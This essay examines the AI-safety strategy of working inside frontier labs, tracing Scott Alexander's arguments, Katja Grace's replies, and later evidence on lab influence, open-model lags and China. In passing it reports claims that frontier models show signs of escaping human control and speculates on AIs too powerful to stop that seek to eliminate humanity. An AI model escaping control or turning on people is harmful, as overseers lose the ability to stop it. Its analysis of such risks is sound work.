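# The AI-safety strategy of working with and inside frontier AI labs

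## What the strategy is and how Scott Alexander argued for it

In AI safety, the inside strategy means trying to make AI safer by working with or inside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, instead of campaigning against them. The main frontier labs are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many people who follow this strategy believe that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. An outside strategy tries to slow or restrain the same companies through public pressure, law or treaty.

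The best-known statement of the reasoning is "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", which the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2022. ("Inside strategy" is a descriptive label, not his phrase.) Alexander asks why AI-safety researchers were not fighting AI companies the way environmentalists fight oil companies, when the companies' progress was reducing the time left to make AI safe. He compares AI in 2022 to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon does fossil fuel "capabilities", Greenpeace does fossil fuel "safety", and everybody goes to the same parties. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. Safety research aims to keep them from causing harm, and it includes alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest capabilities companies.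 Yet many safety researchers thought that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best hope was to delay it.

Readers asked Alexander this question more often than any other about AI safety. They had in mind mild, legal forms of hostility, such as showing disapproval when a friend takes a capabilities job, or campaigning for rules burdensome enough to severely limit the industry, as American restrictions had done to nuclear power. Hardly anyone was trying this. Matthew Barnett (2023) recalled in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that before 2022, people worried about AI risk almost never called for immediate strict regulation.

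The inside strategy is a response to the risks of AI, and someone who expected AI to turn out fine would not need one. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20% in *Pause For Thought* (2023). The strategy's followers may help to build stronger models, but unlike people who do capabilities research for its own sake, they justify the work by its effect on safety and could not defend it if it had none. They can also be friendly toward the labs and still support regulation. Alexander discusses several laws he could accept, some of which the companies might help to draft.

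### Safety advocates founded the labs

Part of the answer to the puzzle is that people worried about AI started the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly everything. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has spoken of pausing as superintelligence comes near so that the world's best mathematicians can examine the systems in detail. Alexander guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place under cautious leaders, who could then check their work without pressure from competitors. He adds that by 2022 Google, DeepMind's parent company, was taking away its autonomy.

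When OpenAI started in 2015, a news headline presented it as a company meant to keep AI from destroying the world. Its founding statement was more measured, saying that human-level AI might benefit society enormously, or do enormous damage if people built or used it wrongly. Adding a second lab probably started a race, so the founders could hardly claim they were avoiding one, and Alexander admits that he never fully worked out their reasoning. A group of OpenAI safety researchers later left to found Anthropic, which they billed as a still more careful alternative. It raised $580 million, most of it, by Alexander's account, from rationalists and effective altruists. Rationalists are a community that formed around blogs and web forums, tries to reason better, and began worrying about superintelligence early. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good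 with their money and careers. These ties to Anthropic have lasted. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander mentions that Jonas Vollmer, who later worked with him on a forecast of where AI is heading, is at an investment firm that bought into Anthropic early.

This history supports the inside strategy because it explains why the labs contain people who listen. It is also awkward for the strategy, because concern about safety played a part in the founding of all three companies, and they became competitors. Alexander acknowledged this in his heading for the passage, "No, We Will Not Stop Hitting Ourselves".

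### The argument in five premises

Taken out of its conversational order, the reasoning in the 2022 post runs as follows.

1. A race is dangerous, so a careful leader should keep its lead. In a race dynamic, competition to be first leaves each competitor less time and money for safety. Companies would still pay for the basic measures that make a product work at all, but would neglect dangers that look distant or theoretical. A single team well in front could study safety at its own pace and hold a system back until it was confident.

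2. A shaming campaign does the most harm to companies capable of shame. Alexander took these to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff mixed with safety advocates. If their leaders saw the light, or their employees grumbled and quit, the lead would pass to the firms just behind, and he named Facebook and Salesforce. Would his readers prefer that OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040, or Facebook in 2044?

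3. Regulation at home does not bind China. A law that slowed every American lab equally would deal with Facebook. But the Chinese government treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security, so the question acquires another option: China in 2048. A treaty like those on arms control seemed to him possible and very hard.

4. Cooperation already brings benefits. The companies fund their safety teams well and give them the latest models to work on, and Alexander thought that the teams did good work. AI researchers at large, from whom the safety field has to recruit, were neutral or friendly toward it. The companies might also agree to stopgap policies. One group was then seeking a common rule on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were hearing it out.

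5. Hostility would forfeit these benefits for little gain. Safety advocates would hurt the companies closest to them and barely touch the rest. They might also lose the goodwill of AI researchers, who could come to regard them as Texas oilmen regard environmentalists. Alexander called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

The argument depends heavily on how far ahead the careful labs are and what they would do with their lead. Alexander conceded that he had made up the dates 2040 and 2044. If the true dates were 2030 and 2060, he wrote, the extra thirty years might transform alignment research, and slowing the careful labs would then look well worth it. He also made only a modest claim for OpenAI, that it would probably try whatever half-baked alignment methods existed by then, even if they took some extra time and money. The race premise also requires AI to be extraordinary.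 In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander pointed out that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity "race" and got rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change and every developed country now has electricity. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, answered the whole argument at length in *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

### What Alexander did not claim

Alexander's post discussed ways to slow AI, though people have often wrongly cited it as a case against doing so. He imagined safety advocates joining a coalition for heavy regulation with trade unions, anti-tech conservatives, civil libertarians and campaigners against biased algorithms. He was ready to accept regulatory capture, where an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. He thought a law that let only three big companies research human-level AI, and made them go slowly, would please both the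 companies and the alignment community. As a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he said he would swallow his pride. He also mentioned limits on the data that companies may train on, and government-backed safety standards.

Alexander wrote that well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already become the kind of company its founders meant to guard against, and he thought it was probably only a matter of time. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the premise that careful companies should stay in front, because a lead is worth much less if the company holding it will stop being careful. He does not resolve this tension. The post ends with the field of AI policy. When he asked people in the field what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was working on it or that it might be a secret.

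In September 2022, Alexander wrote that he had meant *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an overview of different opinions, not a strong defence of one side. People kept citing him as an authority against slowing down, so in *Open Thread 268* (March 2023) he asked them to stop and wrote, "I'm not against it". He had wanted to get past a stage where every few weeks someone wrote that the movement should slow AI without giving specifics, everyone agreed, and nothing happened.

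### A shared aim as the simpler explanation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a reply with a different answer to the puzzle. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* argues that the two camps are close because both think that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level) is the best tool for getting there. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be.

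The author sorts environmentalists by their attitude to the parallel belief, that society should have abundant energy and should get it from fossil fuels. De-growth advocates reject abundant energy. Supporters of solar or nuclear power want abundant energy without fossil fuels. A smaller group accepts fossil fuels and tries to make them cleaner, with scrubbers for coal smoke and pipelines that leak less. People in this group might well attend an oil company's party, and the author compares AI safety researchers to them. The author would like to see more counterparts to the solar and nuclear camp, people who want long-term progress but refuse to treat AGI as inevitable, and who ask whether it would be better to attack disease or ageing directly.

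The reply includes no survey of what researchers believe, but Alexander fits the description. In *Pause For Thought* he guessed that without AI, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century. If the two camps share an ideal, they would probably be friendly even if the strategic argument for friendliness were weak, so the five premises should be tested on their merits, without counting the movement's habits as evidence for them.

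### How Alexander's view moved

In early 2023 OpenAI published a statement on how it would approach AGI. In his response, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Alexander was much more critical of the idea of a careful leader than he had been in the 2022 post. He compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, while remaining an oil company in the meantime. On this view, even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by speeding up the field and leaving alignment researchers fewer years. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though Alexander suspected they were over-reacting.

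He then built the best defence of OpenAI that he could. It assumes that the careful companies are two years ahead and can use that lead to slow down whenever they like. Slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous would give researchers two more years with the models that matter, whereas slowing down now would give them two more years with weak ones. The companies should therefore go full speed now and stop later. Alexander doubted nearly every step. DeepMind had thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI thought the same, and within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. The alignment researchers he spoke to already had as much work as they could handle. The plan also required companies to use their lead for safety just when they could use it to make lucrative products. Although he had lost a good deal of confidence in the first premise,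 he still recommended cooperation. He advised thanking OpenAI, pressing it to say exactly what would trigger its promises, and continuing to prepare for betrayal.

By October 2023 Alexander was also open to capability restraint, meaning deliberate limits on how fast or how far AI capabilities advance. *Pause For Thought* reviews a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Some were pause advocates, who want to halt frontier development, usually by law or treaty, until developers can show it is safe. Alexander would consider a "regulatory" pause, which lasts until governments have an agency to vet new models, or a "surgical" pause, which starts just before AI becomes dangerous and ends before less careful rivals catch up. He wanted a strong pause if other countries joined and a weaker one if they did not. He noted that China's likely refusal was no reason to avoid negotiating,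 since a government can decline to sign a treaty that too few others accept.

His next argument for the inside strategy was about how quickly AI might advance and had little to do with races. From October 2024 he volunteered part-time on "AI 2027", a scenario by a team under Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year. Alexander helped with writing and publicity and takes no credit for the forecast that AI systems will speed up AI research and reach superintelligence by early 2028. If events move that fast, he wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), neither a grassroots campaign nor legislation will arrive in time, and safety will depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team and the willingness of ordinary employees to revolt. He therefore opposed campaigns to make safety-minded staff quit. He was even tempted to urge such people to join, except for the rare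 genius who would greatly accelerate capabilities, but cautioned that he had not checked this idea with experts. He also wanted the labs to publish their safety cases, the arguments that a given system is safe, so that hundreds of people could examine them instead of tens.

His position on China changed more. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that the safety rules then under discussion would cost 1 or 2% as much as a training run, and compares this with America's ten-to-one advantage in computing power. The estimate covers testing and disclosure, not a halt. He wanted any halt to come through a mutual agreement, and in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) he complained that opponents keep attacking a unilateral American pause that almost nobody proposes.

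*My AI Opinions* (June 2026), his fullest recent statement, gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. He supports pause activism "nervously but committedly", and worries that activists will spend their energy attacking alignment researchers and the most safety-conscious labs. He still places a high value on what happens inside companies. If companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary corporate incentives push them, he estimates a 50% chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop would want to eliminate humanity, compared with 20% at their current level of effort. These are personal guesses about the effect of corporate safety work in general, not of the good relations with activists that he defended in 2022. He now rejects the choice between alignment and a pause, because a pause would give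 alignment researchers more time. He thinks most people already know whether they would make a better activist or a better researcher, and that even small differences in aptitude matter more than which path is more effective overall.

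## Would slowing the careful labs only help careless ones?

Slowing a careful lab may give safety researchers more time, but it also risks letting a less careful developer finish first. The trade-off depends on how far behind that developer is. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander imagined OpenAI finishing in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048, but he allowed that the gap might be thirty years instead of four.

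### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if the careful lab builds superintelligence in 2040, and 45% if a careless lab builds it that year. Suppose also that each year of delay removes 3% of the remaining risk, because researchers keep learning. After *n* years of delay, the risk with the careless lab is 45% × 0.97ⁿ.

With a delay of four years, the careless lab's risk is about 40%, so it is better to let the careful lab go first. With a delay of thirty years, the risk is about 18%, and delay is clearly better. The break-even point is about 13 years. If a Chinese developer is as risky as the careless lab, its risk in 2048 is about 35%, so it is still better to let the careful lab go first.

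The break-even point changes a lot with the assumptions. If research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, the break-even point would fall to just under four years, and Facebook in 2044 would be about as safe as OpenAI in 2040. If instead the careless lab's risk started at 33% rather than 45%, the break-even point would be about three years. So people who see little difference between the labs, or who think safety research is moving fast, should be more willing to accept delay than those who think researchers can learn little until they have more powerful models. Nobody has measured any of these quantities well, and people who argue from the race premise are usually guessing at all of them.

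### Ways of slowing down that do not single out friendly firms

Alexander's premise is most convincing against a shaming campaign, because only companies that care about safety can be shamed. Katja Grace begins her reply, which AI Impacts published in December 2022, by pointing out that many other measures count as slowing down. Governments could limit the supply of computing power through rules on chip production and trade, and a chip shortage would hold back careless companies as much as careful ones. Funders could move money from risky projects to safer ones. Researchers could agree in advance on what to do in particular situations, as geneticists did at the Asilomar conference, or publish less, as the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues did in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. A lab could also slow its competitors by releasing fewer useful results.

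Grace also disputes that holding back a valuable technology would be radical. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, though as far as she knows countries never explicitly agreed not to. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. These cases show that countries sometimes hold back a technology despite economic pressure, but none of these technologies offered a country the military and economic advantage people expect from superintelligence. Weapons are a closer comparison, and Grace lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical ones, but adds that they may just not be useful.

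She is less sure about timing. Safety work might be most productive just before AI becomes dangerous, in which case it would be better to save any slowdown for later. Pushing ahead now might also leave less progress to come in a rush later. She thinks these arguments could go either way, and her support for slowing down is tentative.

### Whether it is an arms race at all

People who say "if we stop, they win" assume a particular game. Grace models it with invented payoffs. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case each loses ten units. The table shows one player's average payoff.

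| Chance that building ends in disaster | You build alone | Both build | Only your rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% ("suicide race") | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

In the top row, a player does best by building, regardless of what the rival does. In the middle row, a player does best by copying the rival, so two players who trust each other can both safely hold back. In the bottom row, a player does best by not building, even if the rival builds. With these payoffs, the arms race becomes the copying game at a 45% risk of disaster, and the copying game becomes the suicide race at 90%.

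Alexander's 2023 estimate of a 20% risk would therefore put the world in an ordinary arms race. But Grace concedes that the real loss from extinction is not ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss were a hundred units instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, and Alexander's 20% would be well inside the range where each side should copy the other. So a person can accept Alexander's estimate and still reject the conclusion that a careful developer must race.

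Grace's second model assumes a rival who will race whatever you do. Each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of your safety work also makes your rival's AI safer. Putting all your effort into safety cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. With the numbers Grace picked, including a 7% chance that unaligned AI causes doom, you should still put everything into safety, because a win by a rival who is halfway to full safety is better than a win by you with no safety. Grace uses these models to show that the answer is sensitive to the inputs and often differs from intuition, though she does not think they describe the world well.

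The friends she argued with replied, reasonably, that even if both sides solve alignment, the winner may lock in its own values, and a foolish or cruel winner could waste most of the future's potential. This makes it matter more who wins, which favours racing. Her second model accounts for this by giving the rival a 5% chance of choosing something terrible, and safety is still the better choice. A much higher chance could reverse the result.

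### Whether coordination is hopeless

Grace answers Alexander's doubts about a treaty with China by arguing that coordination does not require an agreement that every country signs. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, spreading good information could achieve much of the coordination, and social disapproval and similar local laws could add to it. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys she cites gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. She guesses that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI labs might be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence.

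Her sand example works only if people agree about the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects enormous profits has an incentive to build. Her objection to the double standard is stronger. People who have spent years on alignment, a problem nobody knew how to solve, dismissed coordination because it looked difficult.

She also thinks short delays are worth having. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligence, had argued that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replies that public opinion can change a lot in a year, as it did in February 2020 when Covid was spreading, and that people who have gained one year may decide to take more. The worked example omits these possibilities because it counts only the research done during a delay.

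### A rule for every lab

Pause advocates mostly ask for all labs to stop, rather than for one careful company to stop while the others carry on. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. PauseAI, a campaign group founded that year, wants an international treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

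The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but they think the world can be ready for it.

The race premise doesn't apply to a rule of this kind, because the rule delays the careless lab too. In the worked example, the careful lab keeps its lead, and its risk falls from 30% to about 27% after four years and 22% after ten. There is no break-even point, because gaining time doesn't require accepting a worse developer. The difficulty is in passing and enforcing the rule. The premise would apply again if a law bound only American companies, with China in Facebook's place, or if some signatories to a treaty secretly broke it.

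### Whether anyone would follow a lab that stopped

Companies still have to decide what to do while no such rule exists. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. He has a large financial stake in the company because his wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and its president. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argues that the AI race is not a coordination problem, where everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. If it were, he says, joining the race would be wrong in the way littering is.

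He thinks the actual situation is different because many players do not want to slow down. Some do not believe in the risks, and others may be happy to accept them for a chance at the most successful business of all time. If Anthropic announced that it was dropping out, its competitors would be delighted and could more easily recruit people who want to be at the frontier. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he thinks progress would slow slightly, mainly because fewer talented people would work on capabilities. He would welcome the slower pace in itself, but he expects the overall effect to be bad.

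Karnofsky largely agrees with pause advocates about what the world as a whole should do. He says that if everyone thought as he does, they would probably pause and then require a strong safety case before anyone went further. He sees no way to get the risk really low without government rules that bind everyone.

His position also counts against Grace's second model, where a lab that drops out of the race still makes its rival safer. Karnofsky doubts that a lab can do this from outside the race, because he thinks competitors copy a safety measure when it puts little burden on them and a successful company has shown that it can use the measure and stay competitive. If he is right, a lab that drops out will pass on much less than half of its safety work, and the case for dropping out is weaker.

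But Karnofsky's main claim is a prediction about how other companies would behave, and he supports it mostly with his impression of the people involved. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the remaining companies might relax a little with one competitor gone, Karnofsky said most of the slowdown would come from the lost staff. If Anthropic's presence is a large part of why OpenAI and Google hurry, that answer leaves out an important effect.

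### How a duty to stay ahead can speed up the race

Shaya Zarkesh believes Anthropic's presence has this effect. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training AI to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic made the world better off.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, accepts that the founders were sincere. But he worries that people who think their lab is the one most likely to do good will see keeping it ahead as an altruistic duty, and will more easily justify giving up a safety principle that would make the lab lose its lead. He was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

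He describes three stages in Anthropic's attitude to advancing the frontier:

1. The company was unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all.
2. It decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it.
3. It came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable, including progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Anthropic was already selling its Claude models when Zarkesh arrived, so he cannot have seen the first stage himself. He connects the overall drift to weaker safety policies, including the removal of a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

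He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race considerably by pushing the frontier itself and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. It has also helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Distillation counts against the race premise, because a follower that learns from the leader will slow down to some extent when the leader does.

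Zarkesh is more worried about trust. Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that it cannot trust others to lead. Thinking better of its competitors would weaken that justification, so the company has a reason to keep thinking badly of them, especially OpenAI. A rival's safety measures then look insincere. In a recent case he cites, OpenAI published figures showing how well its models predict text, which are among the numbers labs guard most closely, and offered them as a possible basis for a shared speed limit. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", though he grants that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its own position. He fears that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to any such scheme and will be unable to tell whether competition is behind them.

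In the letter, Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to make AI's risks known. He praises recent sacrifices it made without waiting for others, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company, postponing its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety.

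Zarkesh doesn't estimate how much slower AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so his letter does not refute Karnofsky on that point. He does report that several labs have publicly supported slowing frontier development to give safety work time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly called for an industry-wide slowdown, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. Public statements are easy to make, but if even some of them are sincere, the leading labs' situation is closer to a coordination problem than it seemed to Karnofsky in 2025. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would benefit first, and Alexander had counted both among the careful companies.

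### How close the followers are

By late 2026 the real gap was much smaller than Alexander's four years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long after a publicly available closed model each open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap was already small in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind.

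The followers are further behind on other measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months on skills used in cyberattacks. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which could make the lag look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those whose questions are kept private. Raschka notes that the leading labs may also have stronger unreleased models.

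A lag of three to ten months supports Alexander's argument against having the careful labs stop by themselves. In the worked example, a three-month delay lowers the careless lab's risk only from 45% to 44.7%. The true delay would be longer if the followers depend on distillation or on the leaders' published ideas, but it would have to be many times longer to reach 13 years.

The same figures weaken another part of his reasoning. He wanted careful companies in front so that they could study safety at their own pace. A company three months ahead can study safety for three months before it loses the lead. In the example, doing so lowers its own risk from 30% to 29.8%. A lead that small is worth defending mainly if the careful lab is much safer from day to day, or if its position helps bring about rules that slow everyone.

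### Whether China would refuse

Such rules would have to include China, and the Chinese position has become harder to interpret since 2022. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay published that November in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. It calls for red lines and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

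Qing Yuan's essay does not call for anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan wants room for industry to experiment, objects to imposing a single model of regulation on every country, and criticises unnamed countries for their export controls. Qing Yuan also proposes that cooperation start with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. It also describes Chinese labs that sound eager to go faster. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

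Resistance to a deal also comes from Washington. In 2022 Grace imagined that the United States might be willing to restrain AI but hold back for fear of China, and that Beijing could then propose that both slow down. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping asked for cooperation on safety while Donald Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

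Neither promise limits how fast AI advances. But American labs now have less reason to assume that Beijing would refuse to discuss a mutual limit, even though nothing suggests that China would slow down alone.

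## Has cooperation given safety advocates influence over the labs?

Alexander's other main premise was that friendly relations give safety advocates influence inside the labs. A lab may grant some forms of influence and refuse others. It can fund safety research, give safety advocates a say in its decisions, let them tell outsiders what they learn, or slow down because of what they find. Alexander hoped that friendly labs would slow down near superintelligence, which would probably cost a company more than the other three.

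### OpenAI from 2017 to 2024

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran, recommended a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably affect the outcome far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

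Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI was influencing Open Philanthropy rather than the reverse. By his count, the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He doubted that OpenAI needed the money and concluded that it was gaining an endorsement as a safety project. People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

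Open Philanthropy planned to assess later whether its partnership with OpenAI had changed what OpenAI did. Any director's influence is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what the board would have done without that director. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

OpenAI made its largest promise of resources in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The pledge didn't include computing power secured later, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI's supply grew. If a lab's computing power quadruples every year, a fifth of its 2023 supply is little more than 1% of its 2025 supply.

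On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal power to do this, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and Sutskever changed sides. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode is evidence that a board's formal control is of little use when employees and investors unite against it. It is a poor test of whether a board can halt a dangerous project, because the directors had not given safety as their public reason.

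Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote, as quoted by The Next Web, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended that October, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months.

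Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing power over what they could publish. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms after journalists exposed them in May, so staff gained this freedom to speak through publicity and a refusal to sign, not through good relations with the company. In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter, in which they asked for protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China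 Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

### One company's failure or a general one

Critics read these events as proof that inside influence fails once it costs money. They argue that a safety team helps a company recruit and look responsible, so the company welcomes it until it competes with products for chips or asks to delay a launch. The board could oversee Altman until its decision threatened the value of shares that many employees held. These critics expect any lab with investors and rivals to eventually behave the same way.

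Defenders answer that one company failed and that its staff could go to a better one, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic in May 2024. Karnofsky makes a related argument about incentives in his 80,000 Hours interview. He says many of Anthropic's best people work there because they want the company to accept a "safety tax", meaning the burden of precautions that a careless rival would skip. Their talent gives the company some slack to use for safety, though he accepts that competition may one day use it up.

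He also advises against trusting any lab because of a single promise or a clever governance structure. He says people should judge a lab on its whole record compared with other companies', or trust none. This is sensible advice, but it gives up much of the assurance that the board seat and the compute pledge were supposed to provide about how a company would behave under pressure. The defence also depends on the better company staying better under the pressures OpenAI faced.

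### Three ways a competitive lab might reduce risk

Karnofsky thinks a lab at the frontier can reduce risk in three ways that are much harder from outside. It can make safety measures cheap enough for other companies to copy. It can win staff and goodwill by being responsible, so that rivals have to compete on responsibility too. And it can use its access to powerful models to give the public evidence about them.

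Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are an example of a cheap measure. The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. In May 2025 the company switched on a package of safeguards that included these filters, which it found it could afford. Some other companies have since added similar filters, according to Anthropic (2026), though it does not show that they were following Anthropic's example. An older example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to develop the method, and it spread across the industry. It also made chatbots much more useful, and Karnofsky acknowledges that some people therefore regard it as a commercial invention. Both examples suggest that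 rivals will copy safety measures that cost them little or help them sell their products.

The best example of labs competing on responsibility is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. It set out which safeguards the company would need before its models reached particular levels of ability. Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea with Christiano and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, after noticing that companies wanted to look responsible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The British government also influenced them by asking labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks, so a lab may now keep one only because the law requires it.

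In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to resist military pressure (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). OpenAI then made a deal with the Pentagon, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, resigned over how the company had gone about it (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). Employees reacted much as Karnofsky's theory predicts, but they did not stop the deal.

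Anthropic has had less success producing evidence for the public. Once its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic admitted that it had largely failed to use these thresholds to build agreement about the danger, and that the federal government had done little.

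Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has promised not to use non-disparagement terms to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. Both are improvements on the conditions Kokotajlo faced at OpenAI. Some information still stays inside the company, and since July 2026 Anthropic has only had to show the fully unredacted reports to 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them.

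### Anthropic's pledge to stop

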